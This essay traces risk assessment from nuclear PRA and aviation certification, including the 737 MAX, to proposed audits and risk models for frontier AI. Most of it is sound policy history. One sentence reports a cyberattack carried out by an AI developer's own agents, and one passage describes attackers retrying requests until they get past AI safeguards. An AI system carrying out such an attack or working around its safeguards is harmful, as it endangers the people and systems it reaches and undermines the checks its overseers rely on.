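Many experts had assumed that the chance of a meltdown was about one in a million, and Rasmussen had expected to confirm it. His 1974 draft put the chance at one in 17,000, almost 60 times higher. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which turned out to matter less.

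The other rows were more comforting. Only about one core melt in 150 would kill ten or more people soon afterwards, because the containment and the weather would usually limit the harm.

Most readers saw only the executive summary, which compared reactors with other dangers. By its estimate, a hundred reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was, and air crashes and fires were far more likely to do so. These comparisons put calculated risks beside risks based on actual counts, and the main charts left out cancers that would appear years later. The summary did give the accident probabilities a margin of error of a factor of five either way, which would put the core-melt figure between one in 4,000 and one in 100,000.

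### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall complained to the NRC that the study had given a misleading impression of certainty. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven experts to review it, under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt estimate in the study they reviewed was too high or too low. They were certain that its margin of error was too small, but could not say by how much. The study had too little data on some parts, used some questionable statistics and lacked a good way to quantify common-cause failures. They also doubted its conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Other mistakes made the risk look higher than it was. For example, the study gave operators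 no credit for improvising, which the crew at Browns Ferry had done during the 1975 fire.

They also pointed out that nobody can prove a set of event and fault trees complete. An analyst can only argue that any missing branches probably add little to the risk. Outsiders could not easily judge that argument, because even expert reviewers struggled to trace a calculation through the report.

Operating experience could not settle the matter either. In February 1979 the NRC's chairman told Congress that licensed commercial reactors had run for about 440 reactor-years (Hendrie (1979), in *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). No water-cooled plant among them had melted its core. If accidents happen at a steady rate *r*, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is

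e^(−*rT*),

which falls to 5% when *rT* is about 3. So a clean record of *T* years rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/*T*. For 440 reactor-years that is about one in 150. The study's estimate was more than 100 times lower, and the whole of that difference rested on calculation. One member of the review group, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give much confidence that the true rate was well below the limit set by experience.

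Lewis and colleagues were more hopeful about the method. They called it sound and wanted the NRC to use it more, especially to decide which dangers deserved the most research and inspection. They advised against relying on it for absolute probabilities unless analysts had adequate data and could quantify the uncertainty.

The NRC accepted the review in January 1979. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said that it no longer considered the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable, but that it supported wider use of PRA. In March, Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer with the same surname as the physicist, sent this statement to the appeal board in a Kansas licensing case, along with a staff survey of how the agency had used the study. The staff had often cited the study but found only three uses that needed further review. In one, they had used it to answer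 an ACRS consultant who was worried about a plant's electricity supply. The staff acknowledged in the survey that such numbers might have helped people dismiss real safety concerns.

### What the study had foreseen

The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months after the NRC's statement. The study had correctly found that small leaks could destroy a core and that operator error was a large part of the risk. It had also predicted that the containment would hold in most of the radioactivity. It had not predicted the sequence in which operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed. The reactor also came from a different manufacturer than the two reactors the team had analysed.

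Six months before the accident, the review group had complained that the NRC's research and rules did not adequately reflect the study's findings on small leaks and human error. The agency had made too little use of the ranking of dangers, the best part of the study, while publicising the overall estimate, which was the weakest.

The accident is also weak evidence about the total probability. If the chance of a meltdown was one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of having one in the first 450 or so reactor-years was about 2%. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's figure was most likely 12 times too high, which would make that chance less than 0.2%. The accident fits better with an estimate that was too low than with one that was too high, although a single accident can't establish a rate, and only about half of this core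 melted.

### Goals for reactor safety

Seven weeks after Three Mile Island, the ACRS, which had opposed official numbers in 1960, asked the NRC to consider adopting some. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, the committee expected engineering judgement to remain the main or only basis for many decisions, but thought numerical goals would give people a yardstick for that judgement.

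In October 1980 the committee proposed a trial set of numbers. Most came in pairs, an upper limit that no plant should exceed and a lower goal. The goal for the probability of melting a large part of the core was less than one in 10,000 per reactor-year. One accident that killed many people counted as somewhat worse than many accidents that killed one or two each. After meeting the limits, a company should keep making improvements as long as they cost less than $1 million for each cancer death prevented, or $5 million for each early death prevented.

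The NRC held workshops, tried out a version for two years and adopted its final policy in August 1986. It contained two numerical objectives:

- For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents.
- For people living within 10 miles, the risk of a fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

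Rasmussen's team had estimated that the average American had about a one in 1,600 chance of dying in an accident each year. The first objective would therefore allow a reactor to add about a one in 1.6 million chance each year.

The trial version had also included the limit of one core melt in 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC left it out of the final policy, although the ACRS had asked for more attention to it. In 1987 the ACRS proposed a hierarchy of goals that ranked the limit below the health objectives, and in June 1990 the NRC called the limit "a very useful subsidiary benchmark". One hundred reactors that exactly met the benchmark would average one core-damage accident a century.

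The committee had good reason not to ask for a much smaller number. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than one in 10,000, given earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures. So it also wanted a containment that would prevent a large release in at least nine out of ten core melts. This adds defence in depth against errors in the calculation, because the containment may still work if the analysts have underestimated the chance of a meltdown.

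The goals cover deaths but not contaminated land. The NRC left sabotage out of the trial policy because it saw no basis for measuring that risk. The agency also spent several years trying to define a "large release" for a guideline that such a release should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. It gave up in 1993, after its staff found that any definition would make the guideline far stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent.

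The NRC did not license plants by these numbers either. In 1990 it said that PRA results were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. It used the goals to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough and whether a proposed rule would improve safety by a worthwhile amount. In 1995 it called for wider use of PRA in all its regulatory work, alongside its older engineering rules and defence in depth.

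### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators chose a much smaller number. Under guidance that the FAA has used for decades, any single failure that would normally destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from the accident record in three steps:

1. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours.
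2. About a tenth of these came from failures of the aircraft's own systems, or one in 10 million hours.
3. An airliner might have about 100 different potential failures of this kind. Dividing the risk equally gives each of them one in a billion hours.

The calculation was 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹. The first two numbers came from experience, but the 100 was a convenient assumption. The aim was only that new aircraft, with their more complicated systems, should be no more dangerous than old ones.

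In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli, computer scientists at NASA, explained why nobody could demonstrate by testing that software fails no more than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula used for reactors, a company would need three billion hours without a failure to rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. This would take a thousand computers running day and night more than 340 years, and the company would have to start again after a significant change to the program.

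One way around this is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. Butler and Finelli replied that the company would then have to prove that the versions fail independently, which takes just as much testing. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found evidence that separately written versions do not fail independently. They tested 27 versions of a program, each written by a different programmer, and many more failed on the same inputs than chance would explain, because the programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult places.

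Regulators have largely accepted this. They let manufacturers calculate failure rates for hardware, but for software they check how carefully the company specified, wrote and tested it instead of asking for a failure rate.

In his book *Rational Accidents* (2024), John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, accepts that airliners are extraordinarily reliable, but he doesn't believe that tests and calculations could have established this reliability in advance. In his account, manufacturers know that their aircraft are safe because they change designs slowly, accumulate enormous numbers of flight hours and learn from crashes. He argues that reactors cannot become safe in the same way, because there are too few of them and society can't tolerate the accidents.

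The arithmetic supports him more on the individual limits than on the total. Checking that aircraft systems cause no more than one accident in 10 million flight hours takes about 30 million hours without one, and the world's airlines fly more than that in a year. Checking an individual limit of one in a billion hours takes three billion hours, or 60 years at 50 million hours a year, by which time most of the aircraft would be retired. A small fleet doesn't fly enough to check even the total. Concorde carried passengers for 24 years without a fatal crash and seemed to be among the safest airliners in the world. After one crash in 2000 it had one of the worst records, because the whole fleet had made fewer than 100,000 flights.

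Calculating the probability of an accident can still be useful, even if Downer is right. An engineer who builds a fault tree might find that one broken wire can disable both flight computers, which is a real fault even if the probability calculated from the tree is wrong.

### Adapting the method to AI

Analysts use a fault tree to calculate the probability of an accident from the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. This is hard to do for a frontier AI model because its behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can divide these into parts with known failure rates.

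In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a research organisation, compare assessing AI risk to modelling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Their method starts with a model's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools or access it has. The assessor traces paths from these to harm in society, and also works backwards from possible harms. For each path, the assessor estimates likelihood and severity in broad bands, typically an order of magnitude wide, and records the evidence and assumptions. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card.

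The resulting estimate is organised expert judgement. It improves on WASH-1400 in one respect, because a critic can find the assumption behind an estimate and dispute it. But a range that reflects the uncertainty about one step becomes very wide when several steps are combined. Suppose a disaster needs three things to happen, and the assessor puts the probability of each between 1% and 10%. Multiplying the low ends gives one in a million, and multiplying the high ends gives one in 1,000. A regulator might be unconcerned by a risk of one in a million but ban the model if the risk were one in 1,000.

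Cyberattacks are easier to quantify, because they happen every day and leave records. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) begins with the harm attackers do without AI, and divides each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. Experts and language models then estimate how AI would change each part of the calculation, given a model's scores on hacking tests. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines these estimates. A computer samples from the network many times to produce a range of answers instead of a single figure.

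The risk model estimates the proportional increase in expected harm and identifies the stages of an attack at which AI helps most. This is close to how the Lewis group thought PRA should be used. Defenders can use a ranking of stages even if the overall estimate is wrong. The weakest step is converting test scores into estimates of real damage, because it relies on opinion. Some of those opinions come from language models, which may share blind spots with one another and with the systems they are assessing.

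This work draws directly on nuclear and aerospace methods. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), thanks advisers and reviewers including Vicki Bier, a nuclear risk analyst who has served on the ACRS, and John McDermid, a British specialist in the safety of aircraft software and other critical systems. It notes that their help does not imply endorsement.

### Numerical limits for AI

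Some scientists want AI companies to calculate an overall probability of catastrophe. In 2025 the MIT physicist Max Tegmark urged them to estimate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system before releasing it, as physicists had estimated the chance of igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test. A company that made this estimate would still need to know what chance was acceptable. Özcan notes that government agencies in the older industries set the acceptable level by weighing benefits against dangers.

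In 2026, major developers and regulators use capability thresholds to decide whether to release a model. None appears to make that decision by comparing a calculated accident probability with a fixed limit. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks developers to sort models into risk tiers by measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that no model has yet reached. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both require large developers to explain how they test for dangerous capabilities. A voluntary Chinese framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, uses "yellow lines" as warnings and "red lines" to mark unacceptable risk.

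California's law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This definition sets numerical thresholds for the harm but not for its probability. A nuclear safety goal would include both.

A capability threshold also covers only part of the path to an accident. Suppose a test shows that a model can help a novice make a weapon. The risk still depends on how many people try, how often the safeguards stop them and how many of the rest succeed. Two equally capable models could differ greatly in risk if one had 1,000 vetted users and the other had 100 million anonymous ones. Thresholds are popular partly because developers can test capabilities now, while nobody has good data on the other factors.

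AI's safety record is still too short to substitute for a calculated probability of an accident. Chatbots based on large language models have been in wide use for about four years. Even if AI had caused no catastrophe in that time, the formula used for reactors would rule out only rates above about three catastrophes every four years. The record therefore provides almost no information, and most of it comes from models that companies have since replaced.

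More data would gradually fix that problem, at least for models that stayed the same, but it would not solve the problem of people who adapt. If two safeguards each miss one dangerous request in 100 and fail independently, one request in 10,000 gets past both. But an attacker can try 10,000 times, keep whatever works and share it with others. The safeguards may also have a common weakness, especially if a company builds both from the same language model. If one in ten of the requests that get past the first also get past the second, the combined rate is one in 1,000. And if the company blocks a method that works, attackers, unlike pumps, will look for another, which changes the probabilities on the other branches of the tree. Much the same difficulty led the NRC to leave sabotage out of its goals.

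Wisakanto and colleagues warn that a capable AI system could add to the problem by failing in ways that nobody had put in the tree. They propose widening the bands and repeating the assessment as the system changes. That is sensible, but it makes the result less useful as a legal limit, because a developer and a regulator could both use the method properly and get answers that differ by a factor of a thousand.

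The numbers are more useful for comparing options within one model of the risk. A developer could compare how much harm a second safeguard and stricter checks on users would each prevent, as the parachute club could compare a new battery with better packing. Many of the errors in the estimates would affect both options and partly cancel out. Using the total as a condition for release is much harder to justify. In 1990 the NRC had more than 100 reactors to study and decades of records on their parts, and it still would not write such a number into a licence.

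## Certification by the manufacturer's own engineers

An airliner has to meet a numerical limit that nobody can check by experiment, so its safety depends heavily on who does the calculations. The manufacturer does most of them, and it also employs many of the engineers who accept the results on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### Approving a design

American airliners need three kinds of approval. A type certificate covers the design, and a production certificate covers the factory. Each aircraft then gets its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The type certificate takes the most engineering, often about five years of it:

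1. The manufacturer and the FAA agree on the certification basis, which is the list of rules the design must meet. The FAA adds special conditions for features that the rules did not foresee.
2. Engineers go through the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one failed, and rate the result as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure gives the crew much more work. A catastrophic one would normally destroy the aircraft.
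3. The two sides agree on a means of compliance for each rule, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a test flight.
4. The manufacturer does this work, and someone with FAA authority decides whether the results comply.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate.

The one-in-a-billion limit applies only to catastrophic failures. A major failure is allowed about once in 100,000 flight hours, or 10,000 times as often. The FAA also expects that no single failure will cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. An engineer who underrates a failure's severity can therefore leave an aircraft dependent on one part.

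### Company engineers with FAA authority

In 1950 Congress let the government delegate certification work to private individuals. For decades the FAA relied mainly on designated engineering representatives, many of whom worked for manufacturers. The FAA appointed them individually, limited each to a speciality such as engines or structures, and dealt with them directly.

In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which gives the authority to a company instead of named people. The company sets up a unit, chooses its members and manages them under FAA-approved procedures. Boeing received its authorization in 2009. Its unit members reported to Boeing managers, and FAA engineers lost much of their direct contact with the people checking the designs.

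Regulators delegate mainly because they have too few staff. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Boeing's unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office supervising it had about 45. Manufacturers also have more specialists in the newest technology and can pay them more than federal salary scales allow.

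Most other countries' aviation authorities also delegate certification work, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned the review after two crashes of the 737 MAX. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, led the review team, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities. In his covering letter, Hart noted that airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. Delegation was clearly compatible with that safety record, though it may not have caused it.

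### Standards written by committee

Industry engineers also help write the standards that they and their colleagues later apply. They do much of this work at RTCA, which began in 1935 as the Radio Technical Commission for Aeronautics, and at SAE International, an engineering society. Committees of people from manufacturers, suppliers, regulators and universities revise a text until nearly all of them can accept it. The FAA then announces that following the document is an acceptable way to meet its rules. A company may use another method if it persuades the FAA that the method is as good.

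RTCA published the first version of DO-178, its standard for aircraft software, in the early 1980s. It wrote the current version, DO-178C, with its European counterpart and published it in 2011. The standard sets objectives for how a company plans, writes, reviews and tests a program, rather than a failure rate. The number of objectives rises with the severity of the worst failure the program could cause.

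| Worst failure | Acceptable frequency (flight hours) | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
| No effect on safety | No limit | E | 0 |

The tests also get stricter. Suppose a program should push the nose down if the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the nose is too high. At level C, the tests must run every instruction at least once, which takes one test with all three conditions true. Level B adds a test in which the program decides not to act. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. This takes four tests, one with all three conditions true and three that each make a different condition false. Level A also requires someone other than the author to check the work for 30 of the 71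 objectives.

All these tests compare the program with its requirements. If the requirements specify that the program use only one sensor, a program that acts on false readings from that sensor will pass. An SAE committee wrote another standard, ARP4754A, to catch mistakes in the requirements themselves. Under it, engineers must check their assumptions against the behaviour of the whole aircraft. Boeing chose to follow ARP4754A on the 737 MAX.

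### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX was the fourth generation of the Boeing 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. Boeing applied to certify it as a change to an existing design, so the FAA had to reassess only the changed parts and whatever they affected. Some of the rules the MAX had to meet dated from 1967. Airlines wanted an aircraft that their 737 pilots could fly without costly simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required such training.

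The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to lift the nose in some manoeuvres. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to push the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Boeing first designed MCAS for steep, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never make, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a major failure, because it expected pilots to notice and correct it quickly.

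In 2016, a year before certification, Boeing found that the MAX also needed MCAS at low speeds. It extended the system to those speeds, allowed it to move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, and removed a condition that had limited it to hard turns. A false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that measures the angle at which air meets the aircraft, could now activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected the stabiliser and the reading was still false, MCAS could activate again. Boeing kept its rating of the failure as major. If it had rated the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor.

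The FAA had delegated most of the 737 MAX's certification plans to Boeing, including the approval of MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments when MCAS changed. Boeing's submissions described MCAS in fragments, and some FAA engineers on the project had little experience with its key technologies. As a result, the FAA had "inadequate awareness" of MCAS and could not independently judge Boeing's plans for certifying it.

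Boeing also asked to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The FAA board that decided how much training pilots needed did not fully understand what MCAS did. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of the pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a faulty sensor. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to a runaway stabiliser, but let the MAX keep flying. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, again after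 a false sensor reading, and killed 157 people.

The FAA grounded the MAX three days later. When the FAA (2021) reviewed Boeing's repairs, it listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares two sensors and acts only once each time they show that the nose is too high.

### Findings on delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review blamed a shortage of experienced FAA staff, especially specialists in how people interact with machines, rather than the amount of delegation in itself. It also reported signs of undue pressure on members of Boeing's unit. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the unit members who replied had perceived possible undue pressure. The review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule for changed designs, but that the rule did not require them to examine how the many small changes might interact.

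*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is a harsher account by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, who spent 18 months on it and collected about 600,000 pages of records. It blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and secrecy, and "grossly insufficient oversight" that resulted from regulatory capture. The staff found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the outcome catastrophic. Several Boeing engineers authorized to act for the FAA knew of this test, but the staff found no sign that they had told the agency.

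Boeing's lack of candor and the FAA's stretched staffing both seem necessary to explain the failure. More FAA engineers could not have assessed the new version of MCAS without knowing about it, and even if Boeing had been more candid, an overstretched FAA office would still have had to spot the danger. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The House staff replied that if a compliant aircraft model could crash twice in five months, the regulations needed repair.

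### Boeing's authority since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept ODA but requires the FAA to approve each unit member and to assign advisers whom members can contact directly. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical systems such as MCAS. Before the FAA delegates work on unusual critical features, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond. Managers who interfere with unit members face civil penalties.

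In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the law found that Boeing had reorganised its unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authorization for three years. It had separately taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did these final checks in alternate weeks. They reached similar findings, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume certifying all its new MAX and 787 aircraft, as Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

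Taking weekly turns with Boeing let the FAA compare the company's checks directly with its own, which regulators can rarely do. But Boeing knew about the comparison and may have been more careful than usual. The checks also cover only whether each aircraft is in the condition it should be, so they would not have caught MCAS, a flaw in the approved design.

### Outside assessors for AI

Developers of frontier AI mostly test their own models, as Boeing tests its own aircraft. Many of the proposals from 2025 and 2026 would add a private outside assessor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. It also warns that designing tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still very difficult.

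Illinois became the first state to require outside audits when its governor signed a law on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, requires each developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may see any material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the premises and can restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

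*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that these audits check whether a company has kept to its own standards. Özcan found that developers define those standards loosely, so a company that promised little could pass easily. An AI model could then be compliant but still dangerous, as the Boeing 737 MAX was.

Under a California law signed in September, a state agency must set up a process by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. An auditor may charge the developer market rates but must not depend on it operationally or let it control the conclusions. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), does not require developers to hire one. A developer might still want an audit because a court can consider it in a lawsuit over harm, although the audit does not settle the case.

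Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would require independent audits of large frontier developers nationwide, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), it would also limit new state rules about catastrophic AI risk and let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

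OpenAI supports the bill, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had proposed annual audits and periodic technical assessments by organisations certified by CAISI, the federal testing centre. CAISI would eventually test the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The FAA has much more power over Boeing, because an airliner cannot carry passengers until the agency certifies its design.

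*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would give the government a larger role. At first, government examiners would inspect every covered developer themselves. If enough competent private verifiers emerged, each developer would be examined twice for each type of risk, once by the government and once by a verifier of its choice. Later, the government could replace most of its own examinations with those of a second verifier, which it would assign. Private verifiers could check whether a developer followed its safety framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework was good enough.

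### Appointing, paying and protecting assessors

All these plans need people who know how to audit a frontier model, and standards for them to apply. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, told Illinois legislators in written testimony that neither existed, and objected that companies could face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to get an audit that nobody yet knew how to do. DO-178 took about 30 years to reach its current form, and AI developers change their systems much faster than Boeing does. California's law calls for working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, which is close to how RTCA works. These groups could agree on basic matters, such as what access an auditor needs, before they agree on how to measure every danger.

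An assessor chosen by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor who writes a damaging report could still lose next year's contract. ARI's second verifier would help, because a large disagreement between the two verifiers would prompt the government to investigate. The European Union has gone further towards public appointment for its AI Act, naming 60 independent experts in June (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*).

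Independent payment is harder to arrange in frontier AI because there are so few developers. ARI proposes sending fees through a regulator-run fund and capping the share of a verifier's revenue that can come from one developer. A verifier with five equal clients would get 20% of its revenue from each, so a 10% cap would force it to find half its revenue elsewhere. Verifiers can also depend on developers for access to models. Stan reports that OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about $400,000 worth of free access to its models, which METR used to investigate a cyberattack by OpenAI's own agents. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. METR could hardly have investigated without OpenAI's cooperation, but another assessor might hesitate to anger a company that supplies its tools.

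Boeing's record suggests that assessors also need a way to reach the regulator without going through the company. The Joint Authorities Technical Review said members of Boeing's certification unit should be able to talk to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. Under the Illinois Senate's text, the developer sends the audit report to the state and may redact it first. The text specifies no way for an auditor who thinks the developer cut something important to raise it with the state.

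ARI would also rotate verifiers and restrict staff from moving between verifiers and the companies they examine. Rotation makes it harder for an assessor to become too friendly with a developer, but it also removes people just as they start to understand the developer's systems. The FAA's engineers were independent of Boeing, but some did not know enough to question it. ARI would therefore have the government permanently do a share of the examinations itself, so that its staff could repeat a verifier's work and recognise a bad audit. In Illinois, the redacted reports will go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, whose staff will have to work out what an auditor might have missed.

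## Written safety cases

An outside auditor can usually judge only what a company chooses to show. One remedy is to make the company submit a safety case, which is its complete, structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British regulators have relied on safety cases for decades in nuclear power, offshore oil, railways and military aircraft.

Safety cases shift the burden of proof from the regulator to the company. Under detailed rules, a company that follows every rule has done its legal duty, and if the rules don't cover a hazard, the regulator has to notice. With a safety case, the law sets a goal, and the company must find its own hazards and show that it controls them. The regulator can refuse permission if the company's argument is unconvincing, without having to prove that the plant is dangerous.

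### A small example

Inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expect a safety case to lead from claims, through arguments, to evidence, according to their guide *Safety cases*. A claim is a checkable statement about the plant. Evidence consists of test results, calculations and operating records, and the argument is the reasoning that links that evidence to the claim.

Nuclear plants store used fuel under water, which keeps it cool. A very short case for such a storage pond, with made-up figures, might look like this:

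- Claim: if the plant loses power, the fuel will stay under water until a crew restores cooling.
- Argument: the water above the fuel will last much longer than the crew needs to bring in a portable pump.
- Evidence: a calculation that the fuel's heat would take about ten days to boil away the 800 tonnes of water above it, and records of drills in which crews connected the pump within 18 hours.

The large margin between 18 hours and ten days depends on the assumption that the pond doesn't leak. If an earthquake cut the power and also cracked the pond, so that it lost 50 tonnes of water an hour, the water above the fuel would run out in 16 hours, two hours before the pump was ready. The calculation and the drill records would still be correct, but the claim would be false. Safety engineers call this kind of reason for doubting a claim a defeater.

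Once the assumption is written down, the operator can strengthen the pond or keep the pump closer. It can also limit the claim to power cuts without an earthquake, which is honest but means another part of the case has to cover earthquakes.

### From reactors to oil platforms

The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper by two safety researchers and a legal scholar at the University of York. Today a nuclear site licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The case starts during early design, mostly as a statement of intentions, and gains evidence before construction and again before operation. The operator normally reviews it at least every ten years.

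The operator must also show that it has made risks "as low as reasonably practicable". It has to keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it would add.

The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases after the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and the fires that followed destroyed the platform and killed 167 people. The platform's operator, Occidental, had a permit system to prevent this kind of mistake. A failure in that system had contributed to a death in 1987, for which a court fined the company.

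Government inspectors had visited the platform regularly and found faults. In the parliamentary debate on the disaster, the opposition spokesman said the Department of Energy employed just eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations (Hansard, 1990). Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought the system itself was also wrong, because it paid too little attention to how Occidental managed safety. He recommended that every operator submit a safety case covering its management, major hazards and means of escape, and that no new installation start work until the regulator had accepted its case. He wanted most rules to set goals but expected that some detailed ones would still be necessary.

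The new regulations came into force in 1993. The best early evidence on them is *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had taken over as the offshore regulator. By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 issues that operators had to resolve before HSE would accept their safety cases, and 575 that might prevent acceptance. In response, operators made changes such as installing new equipment and improving the fire protection of escape routes.

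The evaluation also covered 13 installations whose cases contained enough figures to compare the risk before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths fell about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19, mostly because of work on three old platforms. These were calculations from the operators' own cases, so they don't show that fewer people died. HSE thought the regulations were only one of several causes, since companies had begun making changes as soon as Piper Alpha burned.

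Complying with the regulations cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Managers generally supported the idea of safety cases but complained about the paperwork. More than a fifth of the offshore workers surveyed believed that the regulator wrote the safety cases. This is worrying because the method depends on the operator's own people knowing what their case assumes.

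### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board.

The Nimrod had a safety case, finished 18 months earlier. It had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official 2009 review, quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of deviance*. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

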